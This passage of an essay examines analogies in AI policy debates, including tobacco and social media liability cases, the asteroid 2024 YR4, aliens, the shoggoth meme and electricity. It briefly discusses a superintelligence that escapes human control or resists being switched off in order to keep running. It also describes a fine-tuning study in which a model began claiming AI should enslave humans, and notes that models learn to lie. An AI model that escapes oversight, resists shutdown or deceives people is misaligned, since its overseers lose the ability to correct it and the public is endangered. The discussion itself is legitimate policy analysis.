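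The inventories are probably the best part to copy. Governments could report the largest AI training runs in their territory and any serious incidents long before they agree on limits. This would reduce some of the secrecy that makes AI hard to assess, without first settling the argument about extinction. But countries can stop reporting. *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty* (Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg, 2026) reports that the Trump administration skipped its latest emissions inventory. An AI register would therefore need evidence that other governments can check for themselves, such as chip sales and the electricity use of large data centres.

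## Comparing AI companies to tobacco, oil and social media to argue for liability

People who compare AI companies to tobacco and oil companies blame businesses, while those who compare AI to climate change mostly blame governments for acting too slowly. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons leads listeners to ask how powerful the technology is, but comparing an AI company to a cigarette company leads them to ask what its executives know, what they have told the public and who should pay. Courts can answer these questions about the company without first deciding whether superintelligence is possible. But listeners may also infer that the company is lying, that its product has little value and that lawsuits will eventually remedy the harm.

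AI companies hold a lot of private information about their products and spend heavily to influence the law. But there is no public evidence that they have hidden a known catastrophic danger the way tobacco companies hid the danger of smoking. Liability, the policy that follows most directly from the comparison, works much better for injuries to individual users than for catastrophes.

### How the tobacco companies did it

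Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, describe much of this history. It has five steps:

1. **Internal knowledge.** By the early 1950s, studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the companies privately accepted the results. In 1963 the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that nicotine was addictive.
2. **Funded doubt.** In 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to put people's health first. They also set up a research council that had spent over $130 million by 1986. Lawyers often chose the projects, and they turned down proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous. They did fund research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.
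3. **Lobbying.** A 1965 federal law put a mild warning on cigarette packets but barred states from requiring a stronger one. In the 1990s two companies worked with politicians to cut off federal funding for Stanton Glantz, a scientist who opposed them.
4. **Disclosure through lawsuits.** Leaks in 1994 and a lawsuit by Minnesota brought out millions of pages of internal documents.
5. **Settlement.** In November 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. They also accepted limits on advertising, closed the research council and kept the documents public.

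Before the documents came out, the companies had won almost every case, often by arguing that smokers knew the risks and chose to smoke. The documents made that argument much harder by showing juries that the companies knew more than they said. But the settlement came 44 years after the "Frank Statement", and millions of smokers died in between.

### What oil companies' climate research adds

In the oil comparison, the danger was still a forecast when the companies studied it. Exxon's scientists began modelling global warming in the late 1970s. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran and colleagues compared the company's projections with later temperatures and found that most were accurate. Exxon spent years telling the public that the science was too uncertain to act on. ExxonMobil denies misleading anyone and points out that its scientists published much of their work in journals.

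Oil is a closer match than tobacco in two ways. Oil, like AI, is useful to almost everyone, and an AI company's private forecasts, like an oil company's, could matter as much as any record of past injuries. But blame is harder to assign with oil because many companies and billions of customers contributed to warming. American cities and states that sued oil companies have spent years arguing over which courts should hear their cases. Comparing AI to oil also brings in the partisan divide over climate, which the tobacco comparison mostly avoids.

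### What AI companies know and what they fund

AI companies know things about their systems that outsiders don't. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that AI companies had substantial private information about their systems' risks and only weak obligations to share it. A few weeks earlier, reporters had revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their shares if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise the company, a requirement OpenAI then dropped. This is good evidence of secrecy, but the letter did not identify a particular danger that a company had found and denied.

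The best-known evidence on research funding comes from Abdalla and Abdalla, who examined the public records of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received money directly from large technology companies. Among professors who had published at least one paper on AI ethics, 19 out of 33 (58%) had. When they also counted past jobs and support during graduate school, that number rose to 32.

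These figures show that financial ties were common, but not that companies singled out their potential critics. In the paper's tables, companies had also funded 48 of the 83 AI professors with known funding, again 58%. The simplest explanation is that technology companies fund a lot of AI research, whatever its subject. Abdalla and Abdalla didn't test whether funded professors reached conclusions more favourable to the companies. They say they cannot prove that companies intended to influence academics, because no lawsuit had exposed the relevant documents. The data are also from 2020, before Anthropic existed.

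The paper cites more direct evidence of pressure inside companies. In leaked documents, Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in research on certain topics. But AI companies also fund research into how their systems could go wrong and publish some of the alarming results, which is roughly the opposite of what the tobacco companies' research council did.

Abdalla and Abdalla call their tobacco analogy "polarizing and imperfect" but say, based on informal feedback from readers, that it helped academics who could not see how funding might influence them. Some of these academics trusted peer review to catch any bias until they were reminded that medical journals had peer review too. This is a good use of the analogy because it tests a specific claim, that peer review protects against funders' influence. But Abdalla and Abdalla also say they meant the comparison to prompt a "negative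 gut reaction", and an audience can have that reaction whether or not the companies have done anything similar.

### Public warnings and private lobbying

The most obvious difference is that tobacco executives denied that their product was dangerous, while the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Critics reply that a company can warn about a danger and still fight the rules meant to reduce it.

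OpenAI's record supports the critics. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that he wanted a federal agency to license powerful AI systems. The next month, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models and let the state sue developers over serious harm, arguing that such rules should be federal. The governor vetoed the bill. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve AI companies of state rules in return for voluntary cooperation, which resembles what the tobacco companies gained in 1965. Later that year its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that opposes candidates who favour strict AI laws.

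But opposing a bill isn't the same as lying about a danger, and AI companies don't all lobby for the same things. Anthropic, for example, endorsed a 2025 California law that makes developers publish their safety plans. To show that a company has followed the tobacco pattern, an advocate would need evidence that its private estimates of the risk are higher than its public ones. Without such evidence, it is more accurate to say that the company asks for regulation in general but resists particular laws.

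Warnings can also protect the company that gives them. After 1966, cigarette makers could point to the label on the packet when a smoker sued, and in 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that federal labelling law blocked some claims that cigarette makers should have warned people more strongly. An AI company could similarly argue that its customers knew the risks. A company can be much more frank about extinction than about what its chatbot does to lonely teenagers, so advocates should check which danger a warning covers.

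### From Frances Haugen to the 2026 verdicts

Social media companies faced the tobacco comparison before AI companies did. In October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had copied thousands of internal pages, told a Senate committee that the government acted once it realised tobacco companies were hiding harm. According to one slide in her documents, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. In June 2024 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, called for cigarette-style warning labels on social media. Only Congress could require them nationally, and it did not, but Minnesota, California and New York later passed their own label laws.

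The first major verdicts came in March 2026. A 20-year-old Californian named Kaley said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and decided that they knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users (Duffy, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, 2026). It awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta liable for $2.1 million of the punitive damages and YouTube for $900,000 (Mealey's, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026).

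Internal documents were important here too. KIOS's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $3 million* (2026) describes a Meta document that read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026), from the progressive campaigning outlet Common Dreams, reports that the plaintiff's lawyers compared the products to cigarettes and showed a message in which an Instagram employee wrote, "We're basically pushers."

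The science is less settled than it was for smoking. FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026) says the defence questioned whether "social media addiction" is a valid diagnosis and blamed other causes for Kaley's problems. The jury found that the companies were a substantial cause of one woman's injuries, which doesn't establish how much harm social media does to teenagers in general. The verdict may also be overturned on appeal. Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the judge refused a new trial in June, that Meta filed its appeal in July and that Google planned to do the same.

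The states have won much larger sums. According to The Indian Express' *Meta misled users about Facebook data practices, New Mexico jury finds*, a jury in a New Mexico child-safety case ordered Meta to pay $375 million the day before the Los Angeles verdict, and a judge later added $567 million for teenage mental health. The judge also ordered age checks and time limits. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) describes a federal trial that opened that August. In that case, 29 states accused Meta of illegally collecting children's data, and four of them also brought consumer-protection claims. Meta settled within weeks.

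Accounts of the settlement's size differ. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* gives $17.1 billion and 29 states, while CBS News' *Jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users in Cambridge Analytica case* puts it at up to $18 billion and lists only New Mexico and Florida as refusing to sign. Florida thought the terms were too easy on Meta. The figures may differ because Law360 counted only the states in the federal lawsuit.

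In September another New Mexico jury found that Facebook had misled users about privacy, including in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data from up to 87 million profiles. KRWG's *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (2026) quotes the law professor Peter Ormerod, who doubted that the case would meaningfully punish such a profitable company. The judge then ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. That is about $580 for each of the 43 million violations, and equals nearly five months of Meta's 2024 profit. Meta's $4.2 million share of Kaley's damages equals little more than half an hour of that profit. One injured person's lawsuit can therefore do little to deter a company this size, but a state's lawsuit might, if the award survives appeal.

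### Lawsuits over chatbots

Families have brought similar claims against chatbot companies. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She said the company had designed the product to make children emotionally dependent on it. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead, treating the app as a product for the claims about its design. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denies responsibility.

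American law broadly protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling. A chatbot company may find it harder to use that protection because its own system writes the text, though courts have not settled the question.

These cases closely resemble the social media cases. In both, a company designs a product to hold people's attention and may learn from its own records that some young users are getting worse. These cases have much less in common with one where an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, which can happen without anyone being addicted to AI. A speaker who says "AI is the new tobacco" should say which danger they mean, because many listeners will think of addiction first.

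### The policies that follow

| Policy | Precedent | Possible rule for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | The 1998 tobacco settlement, the verdicts against Meta | Developers pay for harm they could have prevented with reasonable care | Payment comes after the injury |
| Disclosure | Public archives of tobacco documents | Developers publish test results and report serious incidents | Companies may avoid tests that could be used against them |
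| Independent research | The closure of the tobacco research council | Outside researchers get access to models, and companies don't choose the projects | Researchers still depend on companies for access |
| Age limits | Limits on cigarette sales, New Mexico's order to Meta | Companies check ages before offering companion chatbots | Adults and non-users get no protection |
| Warnings | Cigarette labels | Chatbots carry notices about emotional dependence or false answers | People who never use the product get no protection |

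Age limits and warnings suit products that mainly harm their users. A smoker can read the label and decide not to smoke, but a family that loses power after an AI attack on the grid had no such choice. Second-hand smoke is a better precedent for this kind of harm. Governments banned smoking in workplaces rather than relying on warnings to bar staff about smoky air. The equivalent for AI would be a rule restricting developers, such as requiring them to test dangerous systems only on computers with no internet connection.

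Disclosure is the policy that carries over best to AI, because it helps with problems ranging from teenage mental health to loss of control. Governments shouldn't rely on lawsuits alone to force disclosure, since lawsuits can take decades and often end in private settlements before a jury has seen the evidence. The 1998 tobacco settlement avoided part of this problem by requiring the companies to keep their documents public, and a settlement with an AI company could do the same.

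### Benefits, and harm that nobody can repair

Cigarettes have so few benefits that governments can simply aim to reduce smoking, but Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. A listener who takes the tobacco comparison literally may support restrictions on useful products, or may reject the argument because AI is obviously useful.

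Liability can prevent harm as well as compensate for it, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. But a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $1 trillion could earn $50 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, so the release would be bad for society. But the company can lose at most $1 trillion, which makes its own expected loss only $10 billion, so it would still expect to profit from the release.

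As a partial solution, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, and that developers be required to carry insurance. Companies would then pay for some of the catastrophic risk while they still could. This depends on a smaller accident happening first. If a misaligned superintelligence escaped human control without an earlier accident, there might be no court left to hear the case. For that danger, requiring a licence or a test before release makes more sense than relying on lawsuits.

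### British opinion on reining in billionaires

The 2026 report *UK Compass* recommends that advocates present AI regulation as a way to rein in "billionaire tech power". Its lead author, Daniel Stone, also studied race and war metaphors in AI debates. YouGov surveyed 2,911 British adults for the report in November and December 2025. When they had to choose, 63.5% preferred to "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires" and 27.1% preferred to support business and engineers to drive growth.

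| Answer, by voting intention | Conservative | Reform UK | Labour | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit billionaires' power | 47% | 55% | 62% | 90% |
| Help business and engineers | 49% | 34% | 31% | 6% |
| Undecided | 4% | 11% | 7% | 4% |

Green and Reform voters mostly agree despite being on the left and the right, but neither option, as the report quotes it, mentions AI or technology, so the question measured opinions about billionaires in general. It also didn't test whether describing AI regulation this way wins more support than describing it another way. Advocates may not need this description anyway, since 78% of people in the same survey wanted the government to have the power to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems.

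For the report, people also listened to five messages and rated how persuasive they were from 0 to 100. A message about paying artists and writers, which named American technology firms led by billionaires, scored highest at 75.4. A proposal for an independent regulator with power to switch off unsafe systems came second at 72.7, and it named the regulator but no villain. The report concludes that the best messages name who is responsible, a concrete harm and a remedy. That is reasonable advice, but the five messages were about different subjects, so the ratings can't show which of these elements made a message more persuasive.

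The survey did include a randomized test of a related idea. Describing the issue as dependence on the United States raised support for regulation by 10 points, while describing it as competition with China raised support by 2 points. This suggests that the companies or countries a message names can affect support, though the test was not about billionaires or tobacco.

The report also advises campaigners never to present AI itself as the actor, because people need someone to hold accountable. This works well for copyright and jobs, where executives choose what to do. But a misaligned system can do harm that nobody at the company wanted, and a listener who blames greedy billionaires may think a more public-spirited owner would solve the problem. Under negligence law, a company can be responsible for harm it never intended. A speaker can therefore say, more accurately, that the company chose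 to build and release a system it could not reliably control, and that the system then acted against the company's wishes.

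## Comparing superintelligent AI to an asteroid or an alien arrival to argue for preparation

Lawsuits can't help if the first serious AI accident causes human extinction. People who fear such an accident sometimes compare superintelligence, AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, to an asteroid heading for Earth or an alien civilisation on its way here. They use the asteroid comparison to argue that even a modest chance of extinction is worth acting on, and the alien comparison to help listeners imagine something more capable than people, with aims of its own. Both comparisons are useful for these purposes, but they leave out the companies that are building advanced AI and could decide not to.

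### Tegmark and "Don't Look Up"

In April 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark was campaigning for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) asked readers to suppose that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. People would presumably start working to deflect it. He wrote that half of AI researchers gave AI the same odds, but that the main responses had been "denial, mockery, and resignation".

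In *Don't Look Up*, astronomers find a comet that will destroy the Earth, and they can't get politicians or television hosts to care. Tegmark thinks the film fits AI better than climate change, its intended subject. He rewrites common objections to worrying about superintelligence as remarks about an asteroid. For example, some people say talk of extinction distracts from problems such as bias and job losses. Tegmark compares this to refusing to discuss an asteroid because it distracts from climate change.

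His argument holds even if extinction is unlikely. A 5% chance that all 8 billion people die means 400 million expected deaths, and a 0.1% chance still means 8 million, so someone who thinks the researchers are far too gloomy can accept the argument. But the arithmetic doesn't show which action is worth taking, or how much anyone should give up for it.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The asteroid 2024 YR4 is a real example of how governments respond to a small probability of impact. A telescope in Chile detected it on 27 December 2024, and astronomers soon found a slight chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The official threshold for a warning is a chance of impact above 1% for an object more than about 10 metres across (International Asteroid Warning Network, *Final Notification*, 2025). The table shows how the estimated chance changed, using dates from *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth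 Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a NASA review by Borzych (2025).

| Date | Chance of impact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% | Three monitoring centres made their first estimates |
| 29 January 2025 | 1.3% | The network notified the UN, its first such notice outside an exercise |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | NASA's estimate peaked |
| 20 February 2025 | Below 1% | New observations ruled out most of the paths that led to Earth |
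| 24 February 2025 | 0.004% | The network sent its final notice |

No one launched a spacecraft in response to the 3.1% estimate. Space agencies have a separate guideline for planning a mission, which applies to objects wider than 50 metres with more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth within 50 years. The asteroid probably met this guideline, but on 5 February the agencies' planning group decided it was too early to recommend a mission. Telescopes could observe the asteroid until about the end of April, and waiting for those observations would cause little delay.

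This is a good precedent for agreeing in advance on which evidence will trigger which response. Governments could, for instance, require AI developers to report certain test results straight away and keep more expensive measures for worse results. But it is a poor precedent for waiting, because the astronomers knew the date of the possible impact, while nobody knows how long it is safe to wait with AI.

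The stakes also differ greatly. NASA estimates that the asteroid is 53 to 67 metres wide, enough to cause local damage. If an impact were certain to kill a million people, a 3% chance of one would mean 30,000 expected deaths. A danger that would kill all 8 billion people would have the same expected deaths at a probability of about 1 in 270,000. If a 1% chance of a local disaster justifies a notice to every government, a 1% chance of extinction surely justifies at least as much, though it is hard to know whether the chance of extinction is 1%.

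### Measured orbits and researchers' judgments

Astronomers calculated the asteroid's 3.1% chance of impact by working out every orbit consistent with its measured positions and finding what share of those orbits hit the Earth. Suppose, for simplicity, that the asteroid's possible positions on the day form a strip 100 Earth-widths long, all equally likely, with the Earth somewhere inside it. The chance of impact is about 1%. If better measurements shorten the strip to 33 Earth-widths and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3%. If later measurements rule out the part of the strip containing the Earth, the chance falls almost to zero. This is why the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) called the rising estimate "an expected result".

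The astronomers also used some judgment. Borzych says they gave less weight to observations that came without error estimates and threw out those based on old star catalogues. But three centres using their own methods got similar peak probabilities of 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%, and further observations settled whether the asteroid would hit Earth. It still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon, and most astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to find out whether it would. Then the James Webb Space Telescope detected it in February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* reports that the new measurements cut the uncertainty more than thirtyfold, and ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) says it will pass more than 20,000 kilometres from the Moon.

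The figures for AI are opinions. Tegmark took his from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. About 17% of the researchers it contacted replied, or 738 people, and 48% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example. The median answer was 5%. "Half of AI researchers" therefore means about half of those who replied, and some of them may have been thinking of a disaster that humanity would survive.

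Wording also affects the answers. In the larger 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers who were asked about AI causing the outcome in any way gave a median of 5%. Others were asked about the same outcome happening because people couldn't control AI, and their median was 10%. The second figure shouldn't be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. The researchers didn't calculate their answers from a shared model, so the answers didn't have to be consistent.

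Other groups give very different figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and forecasters with excellent records debated such questions. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton sees a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years.

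An estimate of the risk from AI also includes a guess about what people will do, whereas an asteroid doesn't change course because astronomers publish a forecast. Two researchers who agree about the technology may give different probabilities of extinction because one expects strict laws and the other doesn't. Developers can measure how often a system breaks its rules in a test, but turning that rate into a chance of extinction takes assumptions that nobody can currently check.

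If many of the people who build a technology think it might kill everyone, that is a good reason to investigate, so the surveys still have value. But a speaker who puts 5% for AI next to 3.1% for an asteroid should say that only the asteroid's figure is a measurement. Borzych notes that a new asteroid's chance of impact usually falls as observations come in, so the comparison could also lead someone who remembers the 2025 headlines to wrongly expect the danger from AI to disappear in the same way.

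### Nobody builds an asteroid

An asteroid differs from AI in that no company builds it and no government wants to get one before its rivals do. Tegmark recognizes this, and two of the objections he lists are that the asteroid is too valuable to deflect and that it should hit the United States before China gets one. In the film *Don't Look Up*, a technology billionaire similarly persuades the president to call off a working deflection mission so that his company can mine the comet. The fictional comet is a much better comparison for AI than a real one because someone expects to profit from it.

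A listener who pictures an ordinary asteroid may not ask who is responsible. Campanella (2024) likens the emergence of an intelligence that could marginalise humanity to a future asteroid strike, and compares people to gorillas, whose ancestors gave rise to the human line "by pure chance". But companies train AI models deliberately, choosing how much computing power to use, which tests to run and when to release the result, and governments can regulate each of those decisions.

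The asteroid comparison also makes the remedy for AI risk look easier than it is. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft hit a small asteroid and changed its orbit, at a cost of about $325 million, without anyone having to give up something they wanted. Tegmark admits that researchers have no trustworthy plan for keeping superintelligence under control. The pause he favoured would have been technically simple, since companies only had to stop doing something, but it would have delayed useful products. He also writes that "No player can pause alone." The comparison therefore shows why a small chance of extinction matters, but it doesn't explain well why so little has been done about it.

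Comparing AI to an asteroid may have one political advantage over comparing it to climate change or tobacco, because asteroids aren't associated with a party and nobody is to blame for them. No experiment seems to have tested this for AI. *Max Tegmark's new Time article*, a post on an effective altruism forum, speaks favorably of sending Tegmark's essay to newcomers, but that shows only that the essay appeals to someone who is already worried.

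### A message from an alien civilisation

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a talk he gave in November 2013 at a London art gallery to an audience of mostly retired people. He offered them five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity, including a visit from a superior alien civilisation and the invention of superintelligent AI, and chose AI. He then asked them to imagine that aliens had announced they would arrive in thirty to fifty years, which he thought would cause pandemonium. For a later talk he turned this into an exchange of emails, in which humanity answers the aliens with an automatic out-of-office reply.

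Hawking used the same idea in a 2014 newspaper article with Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. In the article, humanity tells the aliens to call when they get here and promises to "leave the lights on".

The message from Russell's aliens gives only a date and makes no threat, and the joke depends on listeners seeing that the date is reason enough to prepare. People wouldn't need to know whether the visitors were friendly before preparing, and not knowing would be a reason to start sooner. The date is now old. Thirty to fifty years from 2013 is 2043 to 2063, whereas keenon's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns*, a newsletter summary of an interview with Hinton, gives 5 to 20 years for superintelligence.

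According to the newsletter's summary, Hinton thinks people should be as concerned as if they had seen an alien invasion fleet through a telescope. This is close to Russell's argument but assumes that the visitors are hostile. In 2023 he told a journalist that it was as if aliens had already landed and people hadn't noticed "because they speak very good English", according to The Spectator's *We may be history*. This second comparison explains why people feel calm, because a chatbot that writes fluent English seems to think as a person does, even though fluency is poor evidence of that.

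In his 2024 book *Nexus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari suggests that "AI" should stand for "alien intelligence", because it reaches decisions in ways that people don't. One of his examples is a move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators took it for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. Harari sees this strangeness as a reason to ban AI systems from passing themselves off as people.

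Comparing AI to aliens draws attention to what it might want and what it could do to get it, whereas comparing it to a bomb mainly raises the question of who has it. The alien comparison also helps people who assume a computer can always be switched off see why that might fail with something smarter than they are that wants to keep running. Aliens could do harm without hating anyone. Tegmark writes that humans wiped out the West African black rhino because they were smarter and had other uses for its habitat and horns.

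The alien comparison also invites an argument about whether AI systems have minds. In the abstract for a talk called *Living with Alien Beings*, Hinton proposes to attack the idea that AI systems can't have subjective experience or genuine desires, and MIT IMES's *Are we creating alien beings?* describes a similar lecture. Critics object to describing AI as a mind at all. But Tegmark expects a dangerous superintelligence to be competent rather than conscious, and a listener can accept the warning without deciding whether AI has subjective experience.

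### The shoggoth

AI researchers also use an alien to describe language models: the shoggoth, a shapeless monster covered in eyes from H.P. Lovecraft's story *At the Mountains of Madness*. In December 2022 a Twitter user called Tetraspace drew one wearing a smiley-face mask to represent a chatbot, and the picture spread widely among people who work on AI. The monster represents a language model that has learned to predict a vast amount of human writing, and the mask represents the further training that makes it answer like a polite assistant. The picture is a warning against judging the model by its politeness.

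There is some evidence for this. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user. After this small amount of narrow training, the normally polite model gave disturbing answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, and sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans.

But the experiment doesn't show that a monster with its own plans was there all along. Training a model to be polite changes the model itself, unlike a mask, which leaves the face behind it unchanged. A model trained on human writing can also imitate many characters, kind and cruel, and it isn't clear that any of them is the real one. The picture is a fair warning about relying on a system's good behaviour in conversation, but it is weak evidence about what the system would do if it stopped behaving well.

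Lovecraft's shoggoths are in one way a better comparison than Russell's alien visitors, because in the story an older civilisation made the shoggoths as labourers and later lost control of them. Few people who see the drawing will have read the story, though, so a speaker would have to tell them this.

### Aliens that companies make

Russell himself says that AI, "unlike aliens, is something over which we have some say." TIME's *Stuart Russell* notes that he spent the first half of his career hastening the aliens' arrival. People could only get ready for an alien fleet that was already on its way, but they can also decide whether AI comes, when, and in what form. A listener who takes the comparison literally may prepare for an arrival that governments could still postpone or prevent.

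A government could inspect or close the data centres where known companies train the most capable models, at least until somebody copied a dangerous model elsewhere. Developers can also run a model thousands of times under different conditions and examine its internal workings, which nobody could do with aliens before they arrived. Models learn a great deal about what people value from human writing, which makes them less strange than real aliens would be. That doesn't make them safe, because they also learn about lying from the same writing.

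Hinton's own proposal depends on this difference. The newsletter reports that he wants developers to give AI something like a mother's instinct to care for her child, since mothers are the only example he knows of powerful beings looking after weaker ones. Nobody could give invading aliens such an instinct. Digital Watch reports that he also compares present AI to a cute tiger cub. This comparison fits his proposal better than the alien one because people choose to raise a cub and can still change their minds while it is small.

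### Whether aliens sound like science fiction

People may laugh at the alien comparison, though there is very little evidence either way. Centauri Dreams' *The Enigma of Contact* (2010) discusses a warning by Hawking about real aliens and predicts that most Americans would find it alarmist, like a bad science fiction film. It cites a 2002 Roper poll in which most Americans were comfortable with, or even excited about, the discovery of an extraterrestrial culture. The prediction is one blogger's guess, the poll is more than twenty years old, and neither concerned AI.

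The poll suggests another problem besides ridicule, which is that some listeners might look forward to an alien arrival. Russell assumed the news would cause pandemonium. The poll doesn't prove him wrong, because discovering a distant civilisation is less frightening than learning that it is coming here, but it does give a speaker reason to explain why the visitors might be dangerous.

In the most relevant experiment, Bingaman and colleagues showed people pictures of film villains. Support for AI was lowest when the pictures came with a written warning, so science fiction didn't seem to make the warning backfire. But the study measured support for AI rather than belief in the danger, and it used killer robots, which are more familiar than a message from aliens.

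Defenders of the comparison reply that superintelligent AI really would be as strange as the comparison suggests. Hawking and his co-authors wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". Tegmark quotes the mathematician I.J. Good, who described in 1965 how a machine cleverer than people could design a better one, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Resembling a film doesn't make a forecast either true or false, so they are right that the resemblance is no reason to dismiss it. But this reply won't help much with an audience that has already stopped listening.

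A speaker who expects that reaction can use Tegmark's rhino example instead. It doesn't sound like science fiction, and it shows how a more intelligent species can destroy another without malice. But it shares the main fault of the alien comparison, because the rhinos had no say in whether humans came into existence.

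## Comparing AI to electricity, fire, the printing press and Y2K to argue for calm

The alien comparison presents AI as something people have never dealt with before. People who think the danger is overstated usually compare AI to something society has already survived. Electricity, fire and the printing press changed the world, and nobody needed an international agency to control them. The Y2K computer bug caused years of alarm and then did little damage. People who make these comparisons usually conclude that governments should regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself, let as many people as possible have it, and deal with harms as they appear.

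The best argument behind these comparisons is that new technologies change the economy slowly, and there is good evidence for this. But an attacker or an AI developer can cause harm long before the average business has reorganised around AI. The history of these technologies is also less reassuring than people who cite it tend to suggest, because many of the safety rules came after people had died.

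### Ng on electricity, Pichai on fire and LeCun on printing

The computer scientist Andrew Ng popularised the phrase "AI is the new electricity" in talks around 2017. He originally meant that AI would transform almost every industry. In 2024 he used a similar comparison to oppose SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate the largest AI models. He argued that safety depends on the application, and that nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its electric motor.

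Ng's comparison to electricity is a good argument for regulating many uses of AI rather than the underlying models. The same language model can be harmless in a spelling checker and dangerous in a hospital, so the hospital needs its own rules. The argument is weaker for a model that can find security flaws in other people's software, because anyone who gets the model gets that ability. Governments also license power companies and set standards for wiring, as well as regulating how electricity is used, so someone who accepts Ng's comparison could reasonably ask for inspections of AI developers.

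Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2018 that AI was more profound than electricity or fire. He added that people had to overcome fire's downsides as well as use it, and that AI was a reason for concern too. Sceptics who borrow the comparison often leave out these caveats.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the printing press to argue for AI models that anyone can download. In a 2024 interview he said that the Ottoman Empire had held back printing in Arabic for about two centuries, partly to protect calligraphers. Historians disagree about how much a ban contributed to the delay. A clearer precedent is England, where Parliament let the law requiring printers to be licensed lapse in 1695. Afterwards the authorities mostly prosecuted people for what they had published. They were regulating how people used the press, and few people now want the licences back. But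 the comparison is weaker for harms such as cyberattacks, because publishing a reply can't undo them the way it can counter a false pamphlet.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI capabilities affect society only as fast as people and institutions adopt them, which they expect to take decades.

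They separate stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, people decide to use those products, and organisations gradually change how they work. A sudden advance in methods doesn't speed up the later stages by the same amount. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, needed more than two decades because they couldn't let cars learn by crashing. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also not written down, so an AI system can't learn it by reading.

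Safety concerns slow adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. In a more recent example of how slowly jobs change, Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, yet employs 55% more radiologists than when Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would replace them.

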